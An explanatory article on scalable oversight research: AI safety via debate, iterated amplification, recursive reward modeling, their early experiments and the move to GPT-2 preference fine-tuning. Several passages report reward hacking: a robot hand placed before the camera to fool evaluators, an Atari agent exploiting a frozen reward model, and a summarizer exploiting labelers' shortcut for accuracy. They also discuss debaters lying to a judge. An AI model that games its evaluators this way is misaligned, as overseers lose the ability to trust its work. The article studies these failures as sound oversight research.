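# How debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling became experiments with language models

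## Three 2018 proposals for supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research concerned with how people can supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot evaluate well without help. Much of it goes back to three proposals that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person decides which one wins. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give those answers on its own. In recursive reward modeling, previously trained AI systems help people judge the work of the next system.

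The three proposals were about abstract agents and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The first experiments used handwritten digits and small algorithmic puzzles. Researchers only later turned the proposals into experiments with language models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict text and often receive further training.

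### Learning from human judgment, and where it fails

A learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. For a board game, a program can calculate the score from the rules. For most useful work nobody can write such a program, so people have to supply the signal, either by demonstrating the task, as when they label photographs, or by judging attempts at it.

All three proposals rely on a method for learning from such judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them any score. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the clip that looked better for the task. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices by giving each piece of behavior a number that estimates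 how a person would rate it. The agent learned to maximize this predicted reward.

The rule for fitting the reward model is short. Add up the predicted reward over each clip and write R₁ and R₂ for the two sums. The model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If the sums are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If clip 1 is ahead by one point, it is about 73 percent, and by three points, about 95 percent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The researchers also assumed that a rater chooses at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

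The method was practical because the reward model stood in for the person nearly all the time. Contractors gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and most tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time. They saw new behavior throughout training, so they could correct the reward model when the agent found a weakness in it. An evaluator made about 900 choices in under an hour to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The method works best on tasks like this, which are hard to specify in code but easy to recognize.

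It also depends entirely on people recognizing good work when they see it. In one of the same team's tests, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers could fix the problem only because they had noticed it. They added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

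In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described some tasks as "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge how an agent performs them. Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Training an agent on actual outcomes can be too slow, since it takes a decade to find out whether a transit system was well designed. If the agent is instead trained on a measurable stand-in such as user satisfaction, and pursues it hard enough, it may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. The three proposals all use AI systems to help the person judge, but they differ in the kind of help those systems give and in how to keep them honest.

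### Debate

Debate takes its training method, self-play, from game-playing programs. A system improves by competing against copies of itself. An agent that starts with random moves faces an opponent that also plays randomly, and the opponent gets stronger as the agent does. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi this way.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, begin with Go. If AlphaZero shows a novice its chosen move, the novice has no idea whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the original copy can answer it, and so on to the end of the game, at which point the novice counts the score. The rules of Go do the judging, and they are far simpler than the play. Irving and colleagues proposed to do the same with questions and arguments, with a person in place of the rules. The game has five steps:

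1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent plays to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge might receive an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. They also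 hope that ordinary self-play would come close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the agents would be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures. Capability matters because a safe method that produces weaker systems may find few users.

#### Why one line of argument can be enough

The paper's example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. At this point the judge would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure is not enough to end it, since the judge may have felt sure after Bob's opening and again after Alice's objection.

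The agents leave much unsaid, such as the beaches of Bali and the summer temperatures in Alaska. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree, and the full reason for the right answer is the whole tree, which is far too large for anyone to read. A debate follows one path through it. If both agents are strong, each steers toward the branch where the other is weakest, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game between two professionals can guess which is better without being able to assess a single move.

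This only works under strict rules of play. An agent that changes its answer loses. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. An agent can also win by exposing a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments, even if it leaves the others unanswered, which competitive debaters would be marked down for. Irving and colleagues thought human judges might find this unintuitive and need explicit instructions. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading argument from Bob may be tempted to keep believing the moving one.

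The rule also causes trouble for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, because the opponent can attack the weakest piece. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state a confidence level for each point, so that an opponent can attack only overconfident claims. In the *AI Safety via Debate* discussion thread that followed the paper's release, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, doubted that this is enough. He argued that even an honest, well-calibrated debater will be overconfident about as often as she is underconfident, and her opponent can look for the points where she was overconfident.

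Dai also asked what a debate looks like when honesty is the best strategy, since both agents would then give the same answer, as the rules allow, and have nothing to argue about. Irving replied that once both agents have given the same true answer, the rest of the game doesn't matter. He thought the open question was what happens close to that point, and in particular whether agents would drift into agreeing on a slightly wrong answer. In a courtroom or a debating contest, somebody has to defend the weaker side. Irving and colleagues let each debater choose the answer it defends because they did not want to train any agent to deceive.

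#### From P to NP to PSPACE

The mathematical part of the proposal replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible." The debaters, however, may have unlimited computing power. The aim is to find out how hard a question H can settle with their help.

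If H answers alone, it can solve the problems in P, the class that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. If a single agent can give H a proposed solution x to check, H can also solve problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even if they are hard to find. One example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every junction exactly once. No known method finds such a trip quickly in every network, but H can quickly check a proposed trip by tracing it.

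With an opponent added, Alice offers x, Bob offers a reply y, and H decides. Alice wins only if she has an x that holds up against every possible y, which a logician writes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "there is an x such that for all y, H accepts." Each further statement adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all," and with it a larger class of problems. Irving and colleagues matched these levels with familiar forms of machine learning.

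| Statements made to the judge | Formula that the judge's verdict settles | Complexity class | Matching form of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning, in which a model copies labeled answers |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning with a judge |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | n alternating quantifiers | ΣₙP | n-round games |
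| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Polynomially many alternating quantifiers | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process for an exponential number of steps, provided that a description of its state at any moment stays small. The paper proves that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate of polynomially many steps, gives the correct answer. The two-line proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be written as a formula of the kind in the table's last row. Two agents who play optimally before H then determine whether that formula is true.

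Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can still judge a debate. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16, when there are actually 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each turn, Alice has to split her count between the two halves of the range, the judge checks that the parts add up, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | True counts | Half that Bob picks |
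|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to claiming that 15 is prime. The judge tests that one number, finds that 15 is 3 times 5, and awards the game to Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she couldn't have avoided giving a false count. The true counts for the two halves add up to 6, so a total of 7 requires a false count for at least one half, and the same happens at each later split if Bob keeps picking a half with a false count. If she had said 6, she could have defended whichever half Bob picked at every split. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the debate takes 100 halvings, whereas checking every number would take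 about 10³⁰ tests.

The judge has very little to do, but Bob must know which half is false, so he has to be able to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes he can, and later revisions of the theory start from this assumption. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the 2018 framework assumed an honest debater who can simulate deterministic AI systems for an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues had already noticed a related weakness. If each step of a simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely, and halving the simulation will never expose her. They left that problem open and called the comparison with complexity theory an analogy. The analogy does suggest that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit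 what the agents can learn.

#### From the game to a training method

Irving and colleagues added several features to bring the game closer to real tasks. When a question involves more material than a person can read, the agents may show the judge small parts of it, provided that these cannot be false. When there are too many debates for people to judge, a reward model trained to predict human verdicts judges most of them. Since judging is supposed to be easier than debating, this model can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. If the agent has to act in the world, for example by operating a robot, each action gets its own debate.

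All of this happens during training. Afterwards, the agent can answer without a debate, just as a chess player who trained against strong opponents can find a good move alone. The agent could still debate itself to strengthen an answer, but the safety argument does not depend on it.

Much of the paper lists reasons the scheme might fail, most often because of the human judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a single line of argument may rely on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not. Debates may also fail to settle if each new statement swings the judge to the other side, which researchers can measure by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. Self-play could also cause failures, since two agents might both become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to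 the first copy that starts lying again.

Some questions are too hard for any debate to settle, so the judge has to reward an agent that admits ignorance and can show that its ignorance is justified. If this reward is too easy to win, every debate will end with a claim of ignorance. Irving and colleagues conceded that researchers could only partly measure whether they had made it too easy or too hard.

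### Iterated amplification

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand amplification, which is similar but has no opposing sides. In amplification, a person, H, works with an AI model, X. Given a question that is too hard to answer alone, H breaks it into smaller questions, gives each one to a copy of X, and combines the replies into an answer. Christiano and colleagues write this combined system as Amplify^H(X). X then learns to give the combined system's answers directly. This improves X, which improves the combined system, and the cycle repeats.

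The learning half of the cycle is called distillation, in which one model learns to do in a single step what a larger, slower system did in many steps. The term comes from *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a 2018 guest post by Ajeya Cotra that summarized Christiano's scheme.

In *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI explained that the method requires a person who can identify the smaller pieces that make up any piece of a task and can do the smallest ones. For example, someone defending a network of servers and routers can divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After many divisions, the question is whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious, which a person can answer.

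#### Four processes in parallel

Asking a person to take part in every training example would cost too much. Christiano and colleagues therefore train another model, the human-predictor H', to imitate what the person does when working with X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of X. H asks a subquestion, X replies, and this repeats a fixed number of times before H gives a final answer. The system records every step.
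2. H' learns from these records to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestion H asks next and how H combines the replies.
3. H' takes H's place, and Amplify^H'(X) answers a much larger supply of questions. The system records each question with its answer.
4. X learns from these pairs by supervised learning. This is the distillation step.

H' has an easier job than X because it only has to learn how to divide a question and combine the answers to its parts. It should therefore need far fewer human examples than a model that learns the entire task from people. The person's behavior depends on X's replies, and X keeps changing, so H' has to continue learning throughout training.

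#### A worked example: powers of a permutation

A puzzle in the amplification paper illustrates the cycle. A permutation σ sends each item in a list to an item in the same list, with no two going to the same place. With eight items, for example, σ might send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1, while 4, 6 and 8 form a separate loop. The task is to find where an item ends up after σ is applied many times. H can look up a single application at any time. H also knows how to split the work by doing half the steps, rounded down, then doing the same number again from the resulting item, and adding one more step if the total is odd.

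At the start X answers at random, so its answers don't help H. H can work out two or three applications alone. For example, three lookups take 1 to 3, then to 5, then to 2. X trains on many such answers until it can give the result of three applications in one step.

The next question is where six applications take 1. H asks X where three applications take 1 and gets 2, then asks where three applications take 2 and gets 3, so six applications take 1 to 3. X trains on this answer and others like it until it can also do six applications in one step. H can now handle thirteen applications by splitting them into six, six and one. X gives 3 for six applications from 1 and 5 for six more from 3, and H looks up the last step, from 5 to 2. Following the arrows thirteen times by hand also leads to 2.

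After the first round, in which H made up to three lookups alone, H needs at most two questions and one lookup per answer. The highest power the system can handle still roughly doubles with every round, from 3 to 7, 15, 31 and 63. The larger ambition relies on the same kind of growth. If every question splits into ten and the splitting goes five levels deep, there are 100,000 small questions at the bottom, and the trained model has to match what a very large team of people would have produced by answering all of them. Errors can also carry over into later rounds. If X gets one of the two sixfold steps wrong, the answer for thirteen will nearly always be wrong too, and X will then train on it.

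As with debate, the procedure is used only during training. Afterwards X answers directly, and the method it has learned need not resemble H's way of dividing the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider this freedom important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole problem at once.

#### What the person contributes

AlphaZero improves in a similar loop. A slow search through possible moves plays better than the network alone, and the network learns to imitate the search. But Go has a rule for who has won, while amplification has no outside objective. What counts as a good answer depends only on how the person divides questions and weighs the replies. Comparing two designs for a transit system, for instance, means estimating costs, forecasting ridership and looking for risks, but also deciding how much a quiet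 neighborhood is worth against a faster commute. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these value judgments along with the skills.

The scheme assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy of X alone. Otherwise, X has nothing to learn from the combined system. Christiano and colleagues argue that this condition is easy to meet. The collaboration can be inefficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10 percent better than one. The copies can work one after another, so a task need not divide into parallel parts. Human organizations often outperform individuals even though their members have competing careers and conflicting preferences, a problem the copies don't have.

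That last point is an argument from analogy, and it gives little evidence about people who each see only a small fragment of a problem. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy puzzles, using a hand-written algorithm in place of H. They acknowledged that these tests give no information about whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. They also noted that somebody has to make sure the training questions include all the subquestions that will come up along the way.

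#### How amplification compares with debate

Mathematicians can define the complexity class PSPACE through two-player games of polynomial length or through recursion of polynomial depth. Debate corresponds to the game and amplification to the recursion, so in theory they can solve the same class of problems. Irving and colleagues also found that the two methods make similar assumptions about people. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie before a human judge, while amplification assumes that lying is harder than asking questions.

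In amplification a person chooses the subquestions, and finding the one that exposes a flaw may take superhuman skill, whereas in debate a trained opponent looks for the flaw. A debate over the best of many destinations needs only two moves, because Bob can name a better one, while an amplification tree must keep splitting the list and gets deeper as the list grows. In the discussion thread Christiano described this as debate's main advantage. An error deep in an amplification tree might never come up during training, but a debater trained to win has an incentive to steer toward it. Irving thought it was too early to say which method would work better in practice.

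### Recursive reward modeling

The third proposal builds directly on the reward models of 2017. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) aim to create agents that behave as their user intends. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and an agent learns by reinforcement learning how to achieve it. The user has to recognize a good result but does not have to know which actions lead to it. In principle, the agent can therefore find solutions that would never have occurred to the user.

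They make two assumptions. Assumption 1 is that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." Most people manage to learn what others want, and machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as what makes something a picture of a cat. Assumption 2 is that for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. If that is true, users can train agents to do things they could not do themselves.

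Leike and colleagues note an exception when there are few possible outcomes. Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question, for example, may be as hard as finding it, because a bare "yes" gives the user nothing to inspect. They argue that checking becomes easier than finding the answer again if the user also asks for an explanation, since it is usually easier to assess an explanation than to come up with one. This exception matters for the later experiments because many of them ask a judge to choose between two answers.

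#### Agents that help to evaluate agents

Ordinary reward modeling stops working when the user cannot judge outcomes unaided. The subject may be too technical, like machine code, or too large, like a company's network. The effects may also take years to appear, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Recursive reward modeling addresses this by applying reward modeling to the evaluation itself. The user trains the first agent, A(1), with unaided feedback. Each agent A(k−1) then helps the user evaluate the behavior of the next agent, A(k), and this assisted feedback trains the reward model for A(k). The agent can help by summarizing large amounts of data, solving smaller problems the user delegates, or interpreting what happens inside A(k).

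If an agent is learning to write fantasy novels, the user has to read an entire book to give one reward, and the agent needs a great many rewards. Helper agents can instead summarize the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose, and the user rates the novel based on their reports. These jobs are simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the helpers with ordinary reward models. In a second example from Leike and colleagues, one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and another reviews whether the experiments were sound and the paper reports them accurately. Human peer review already relies on the premise that readers can assess papers they could not have written.

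The helper's job has to be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to evaluate, or the recursion cannot start. The helpers' reports together have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the plot makes sense, nothing stops the novelist agent from writing one that doesn't. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check while another looks for what the list leaves out.

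*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes recursive reward modeling as a version of iterated amplification in which the model being trained learns from a reward model instead of copying answers. The scheme also fits into the polynomial hierarchy, the series of complexity classes between P and PSPACE. Agent A₂ proposes a behavior x, agent A₁ responds with some assistance y, and the user evaluates both, which again gives the pattern ∃x ∀y. Each further level of helpers adds another alternation of quantifiers.

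#### Whether errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of A(k−1) lead to larger mistakes in A(k). Suppose that the plot summarizer tends to skip over contradictions. The user then gives high ratings to novels that contradict themselves, the reward model learns not to penalize contradictions, and the novelist has no reason to avoid them. If that novelist later helps to evaluate something more ambitious, its evaluations will have the same blind spot. Training might dampen small errors, for example by using several agents together or by training some of them to look for mistakes. If one could prove a limit on the growth of errors, an argument for the whole chain would work like mathematical induction, since the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent helps to produce another.

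Reinforcement learning makes the question more pressing because it can lead agents to find and exploit flaws in the reward model. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. Continued feedback during training is one defense, but it works only if the user, with all the assistance available, can see that something has gone wrong. The agents in this proposal also send emails or operate equipment, and some of their mistakes may be impossible to undo, so a reward model that learns only from disasters that have already happened would be of little use. Leike and colleagues explicitly offered their proposal as a research direction with no guarantee of success.

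### What the proposals assumed

Some of these assumptions are central claims in the three proposals, and others are mentioned only in passing. Anyone running an experiment with language models has to keep, change or drop each one.

1. In debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, provided that the human judge is good enough.
2. Debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. Nobody has to defend a falsehood.
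3. Debate is necessary only in training. Afterwards the agent gives its answer without an opponent or a judge.
4. Agents start from random behavior, in debate as well as in amplification, and acquire their skills within the training scheme.
5. In amplification, a person can divide a hard task into easier ones, and a person who coordinates several copies of a model does better than one copy.
6. In recursive reward modeling, a model can learn what the user wants, and for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.
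7. Agents may act in an environment as well as answer questions. Recursive reward modeling is about such agents from the outset, and debate covers them by holding one debate for each action.

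## First tests with pixels and puzzles, and the move to language models

Irving and colleagues wanted two AI systems to debate in ordinary language before a human judge. This was out of reach in 2018 because programs for open conversation were still far from human performance, and their quality was hard to measure. So Irving and colleagues divided the work between human debaters, who could test whether people can follow and judge an argument, and machine learning systems, which could play the game with images, where each statement is a single pixel.

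They also needed debaters who were better than the judge, but most AI systems of the time were worse than people. They solved this by showing the debaters something the judge couldn't see and limiting how much of it the debaters could reveal. As they put it, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more." Many later experiments with language models use the same arrangement, which researchers call an information gap, though it is debatable whether extra knowledge is a fair substitute for better reasoning.

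The limit matters because debaters who could reveal everything would give the judge the answer. Irving and colleagues also suggested a text version, in which the debaters read a Wikipedia page and may show the judge only one word of it.

### A debate over a hidden digit

"AI safety via debate" reports one completed experiment with AI debaters, which used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained in advance to name a digit from a few of its inked pixels, chosen at random. It named the right digit for 59.4 percent of the images when given six pixels and 48.2 percent when given four. Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

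Both debaters saw the full image. One had to name the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing one inked pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and neither could fake a pixel. The judge scored each of the ten digits based on the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. If the image showed a 5 and the liar claimed it was an 8, the liar would want to reveal parts of the stroke that the two digits share, while the honest debater would want to reveal parts that an 8 lacks.

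Unlike in the proposal, Irving and colleagues chose which debater had to lie, because this makes the result easy to interpret. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learned to play optimally would become honest.

The debaters chose their moves by search, without any training. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 possible continuations, checked the judge's verdict at the end of each, and spent more effort on the promising ones. It then played the move it had tried most often. Because the search could consult the judge freely, it played close to optimally against that judge. The experiment therefore tests whether the game favors the truth when both sides play well, but not whether training would produce such players. The judge stayed fixed too, since training it during the game would have required the true labels, and debate is supposed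 to work without them.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar not committed | Honest debater wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns differ in whether the liar has to name its digit before the first pixel. Without that commitment, the judge picks from all ten digits and the liar wins if the verdict is any wrong digit. If the honest debater reveals a pixel that rules out an 8, an uncommitted liar can steer the judge toward a 3, but a liar committed to the 8 has to keep defending it. Commitment raised the honest debater's win rate by about 25 percentage points with four pixels and by more than 14 with six. Under the same rule, Alice would have lost the vacation debate if she had switched from Alaska to Hawaii. A short debate can settle a large question only if each side has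 to defend a fixed claim, because the opponent then has far fewer arguments to answer.

The debate results can be compared with the judge's unaided accuracy, even though choosing between two digits is easier than picking from ten, because the true digit still had to beat every other digit. The search played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any one of them succeeded. This gave the liar a small advantage, because the search was noisy and the liar had nine chances to get lucky. Irving and colleagues reduced this advantage by averaging three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest debater won 83.8 percent of the time with four pixels and 87.7 percent with six.

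The order of moves mattered too. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0 percent of the games when it moved first and 68.4 percent when it moved second. With commitment, the gap shrank to about three points.

Even with near-perfect play and an opponent that had to commit to one false label, the honest debater lost on about one image in nine in the six-pixel game. The PSPACE theorem lets the designer choose a judge that suits the problem, but this judge was an ordinary classifier that made mistakes. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules only let debaters reveal inked pixels. An honest debater could otherwise have disproved an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

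### Five puzzles for amplification

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles, including the repeated permutation from the worked example above. In each, the model X receives a large set of facts and must answer questions about them. A short hand-written program takes the place of the person H. It never sees all the facts at once, but it can look up individual ones and ask X questions.

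| Puzzle | Question for X | How the program divides it | Uses of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 applications of the permutation? | Do half the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions, many of which combine two earlier variables? | Look up the definition, ask for the two earlier values, combine them | 6,000 |
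| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match a pattern such as 0 ? ? 1 ? ?, where ? can be 0 or 1? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains a given point? | Ask for a point on the way to the labeled one, then for the label of that point's group | 20,000 |
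| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |

Most of these rules reduce a question to smaller ones, but the shortest-path puzzle also needs one that doesn't. To find the first point on the route, the program queries X with the same question and gets a candidate. It gets a second candidate by either querying X again or picking a random neighbor of the starting point. It checks that both are neighbors of the starting point, uses X to estimate how far each is from the destination, and returns the closer one. The result is only slightly better than X's own guess, but training X on it gives the next round a better guess to start from. Christiano and colleagues had argued that a combined system only needs to do a little better than X, and a small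 improvement was enough for this puzzle.

Training started with puzzles of size 8 and moved to a larger size, up to 64, whenever the network X matched at least 85 percent of its training answers. For comparison, the researchers trained a second network on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five types of puzzle and learned at worst modestly more slowly than the second network. It used about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers.

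Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification used the decomposition program between 6,000 and 24,000 times. X still trained on an enormous number of questions, but it produced the answers itself by working with H', so amplification needed less work from the expert.

The size of the saving is weak evidence about other tasks, because a rule like "do half, then the other half" is very easy to imitate. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations, and suggested that predicting a real person's decisions might require a high-quality language model. They also measured accuracy at different depths of question and found that X was always less accurate than the combined system it was copying. The combined system was slightly less accurate at each depth than X was one level below, because it needs several correct replies from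 X to produce one answer.

They named four simplifications. A program divided the questions, so H' never had to learn the messy ways people would divide them. The puzzles all had answers that a computer could calculate, which made progress easy to check, but amplification is meant for tasks without such answers. X learned by copying the combined system's answers, but in many important applications the researchers expected to train a reward model on the combined system and have X maximize the reward. Finally, the researchers had a ready-made set of training questions that covered the subquestions.

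Recursive reward modeling had no experiment of its own. Leike and colleagues presented the novelist and the research-paper writer as hypothetical examples. The Atari agent that exploited a frozen reward model came from an earlier paper on ordinary reward modeling, in which no agent helped the evaluator.

### Training GPT-2 on human preferences

In the Future of Life Institute's March 2019 podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said the debate experiments had used images because images are easier, and that his team at OpenAI was trying to move to language. People discuss abstract and moral questions in language, so a method that draws on human reasoning has to work in language too.

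Irving planned to start with very short debates. He called the team's current work "zero step debate", or one-step debate, in which a model answers a question and a person judges the answer. A two-step debate adds one counterargument, which can be as simple as pointing to the word or phrase where the answer goes wrong. A single language model could play both parts if training rewarded it first for answering well and then for refuting the answer. Irving also pointed out that predicting a judge's verdict becomes a standard language task, because the model reads text and outputs a number. Safety researchers could therefore adopt each new language model as it appeared. He was unsure whether language models would be enough for the debaters, or whether they would also need a search through possible moves like the one in AlphaGo Zero.

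Six months later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) studied the simplest case, in which people judge a model's output directly, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The team included all three people who wrote the debate paper. They wrote that language is particularly important when an agent has to communicate back to a person to get more accurate supervision, and they cited debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as examples. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they called language "a necessary ingredient for algorithms such as amplification and debate."

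Ziegler and colleagues started with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages. They used the version with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Agents in the 2018 proposals begin with random behavior and learn everything within the scheme, but GPT-2 could already write fluent English, so the researchers only had to adjust what it wrote.

Labelers saw four outputs for the same input and picked the best. The reward model used the rule from the Atari experiments, extended to four options, so the predicted probability that a labeler picks option 1 is

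exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

If one option scores a point more than three equal rivals, the probability is about 48 percent. GPT-2 then learned by reinforcement learning to maximize a modified reward:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the predicted reward for a piece of text, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would write it, and π is the probability that the current model would. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For news articles β was 0.1, so a summary that training has made 20 times as likely loses about 0.3 points, where one point is the standard deviation of the rewards for the original model's outputs. Without the penalty, the model could move toward incoherent text that happens to get a high predicted reward.

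#### Style was easy to teach

In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive and happy tone or with vivid physical description. Labelers preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the original GPT-2 in 88 percent of cases for tone and 86 percent for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to score highly on a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to rate how positive a text was. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 percent of the time.

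#### Summaries went wrong

The other two tasks were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, with up to 60,000 comparisons each. For each pairing, Ziegler and colleagues had three labelers compare summaries of 1,024 texts and used the majority's choice.

| Trained model's summary compared with | Trained model preferred, Reddit posts | Trained model preferred, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by the original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
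| Summary by GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

As expected for its size, the model was not better than human writers. It had learned to copy, taking 71 percent of its sentences straight from the text on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. It copied selectively, usually skipping greetings and other unhelpful openings, but taking the first three sentences worked slightly better.

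Copying has the advantage that the copied sentences are usually still true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, and found that 26 of the trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. The model that imitated human-written summaries produced 8 accurate Reddit summaries and 19 accurate news summaries, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging unrelated sentences. The researchers instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy but gave them no instruction to penalize copying.

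That doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at capturing the main point. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labelers wanted to work quickly and that checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. The reward model learned this shortcut and the language model exploited it, much as the simulated robot had learned to hold its manipulator in front of the camera. This time the researchers didn't catch the problem during training. The labels arrived while the model was training, often within half an hour, leaving little time to check their quality.

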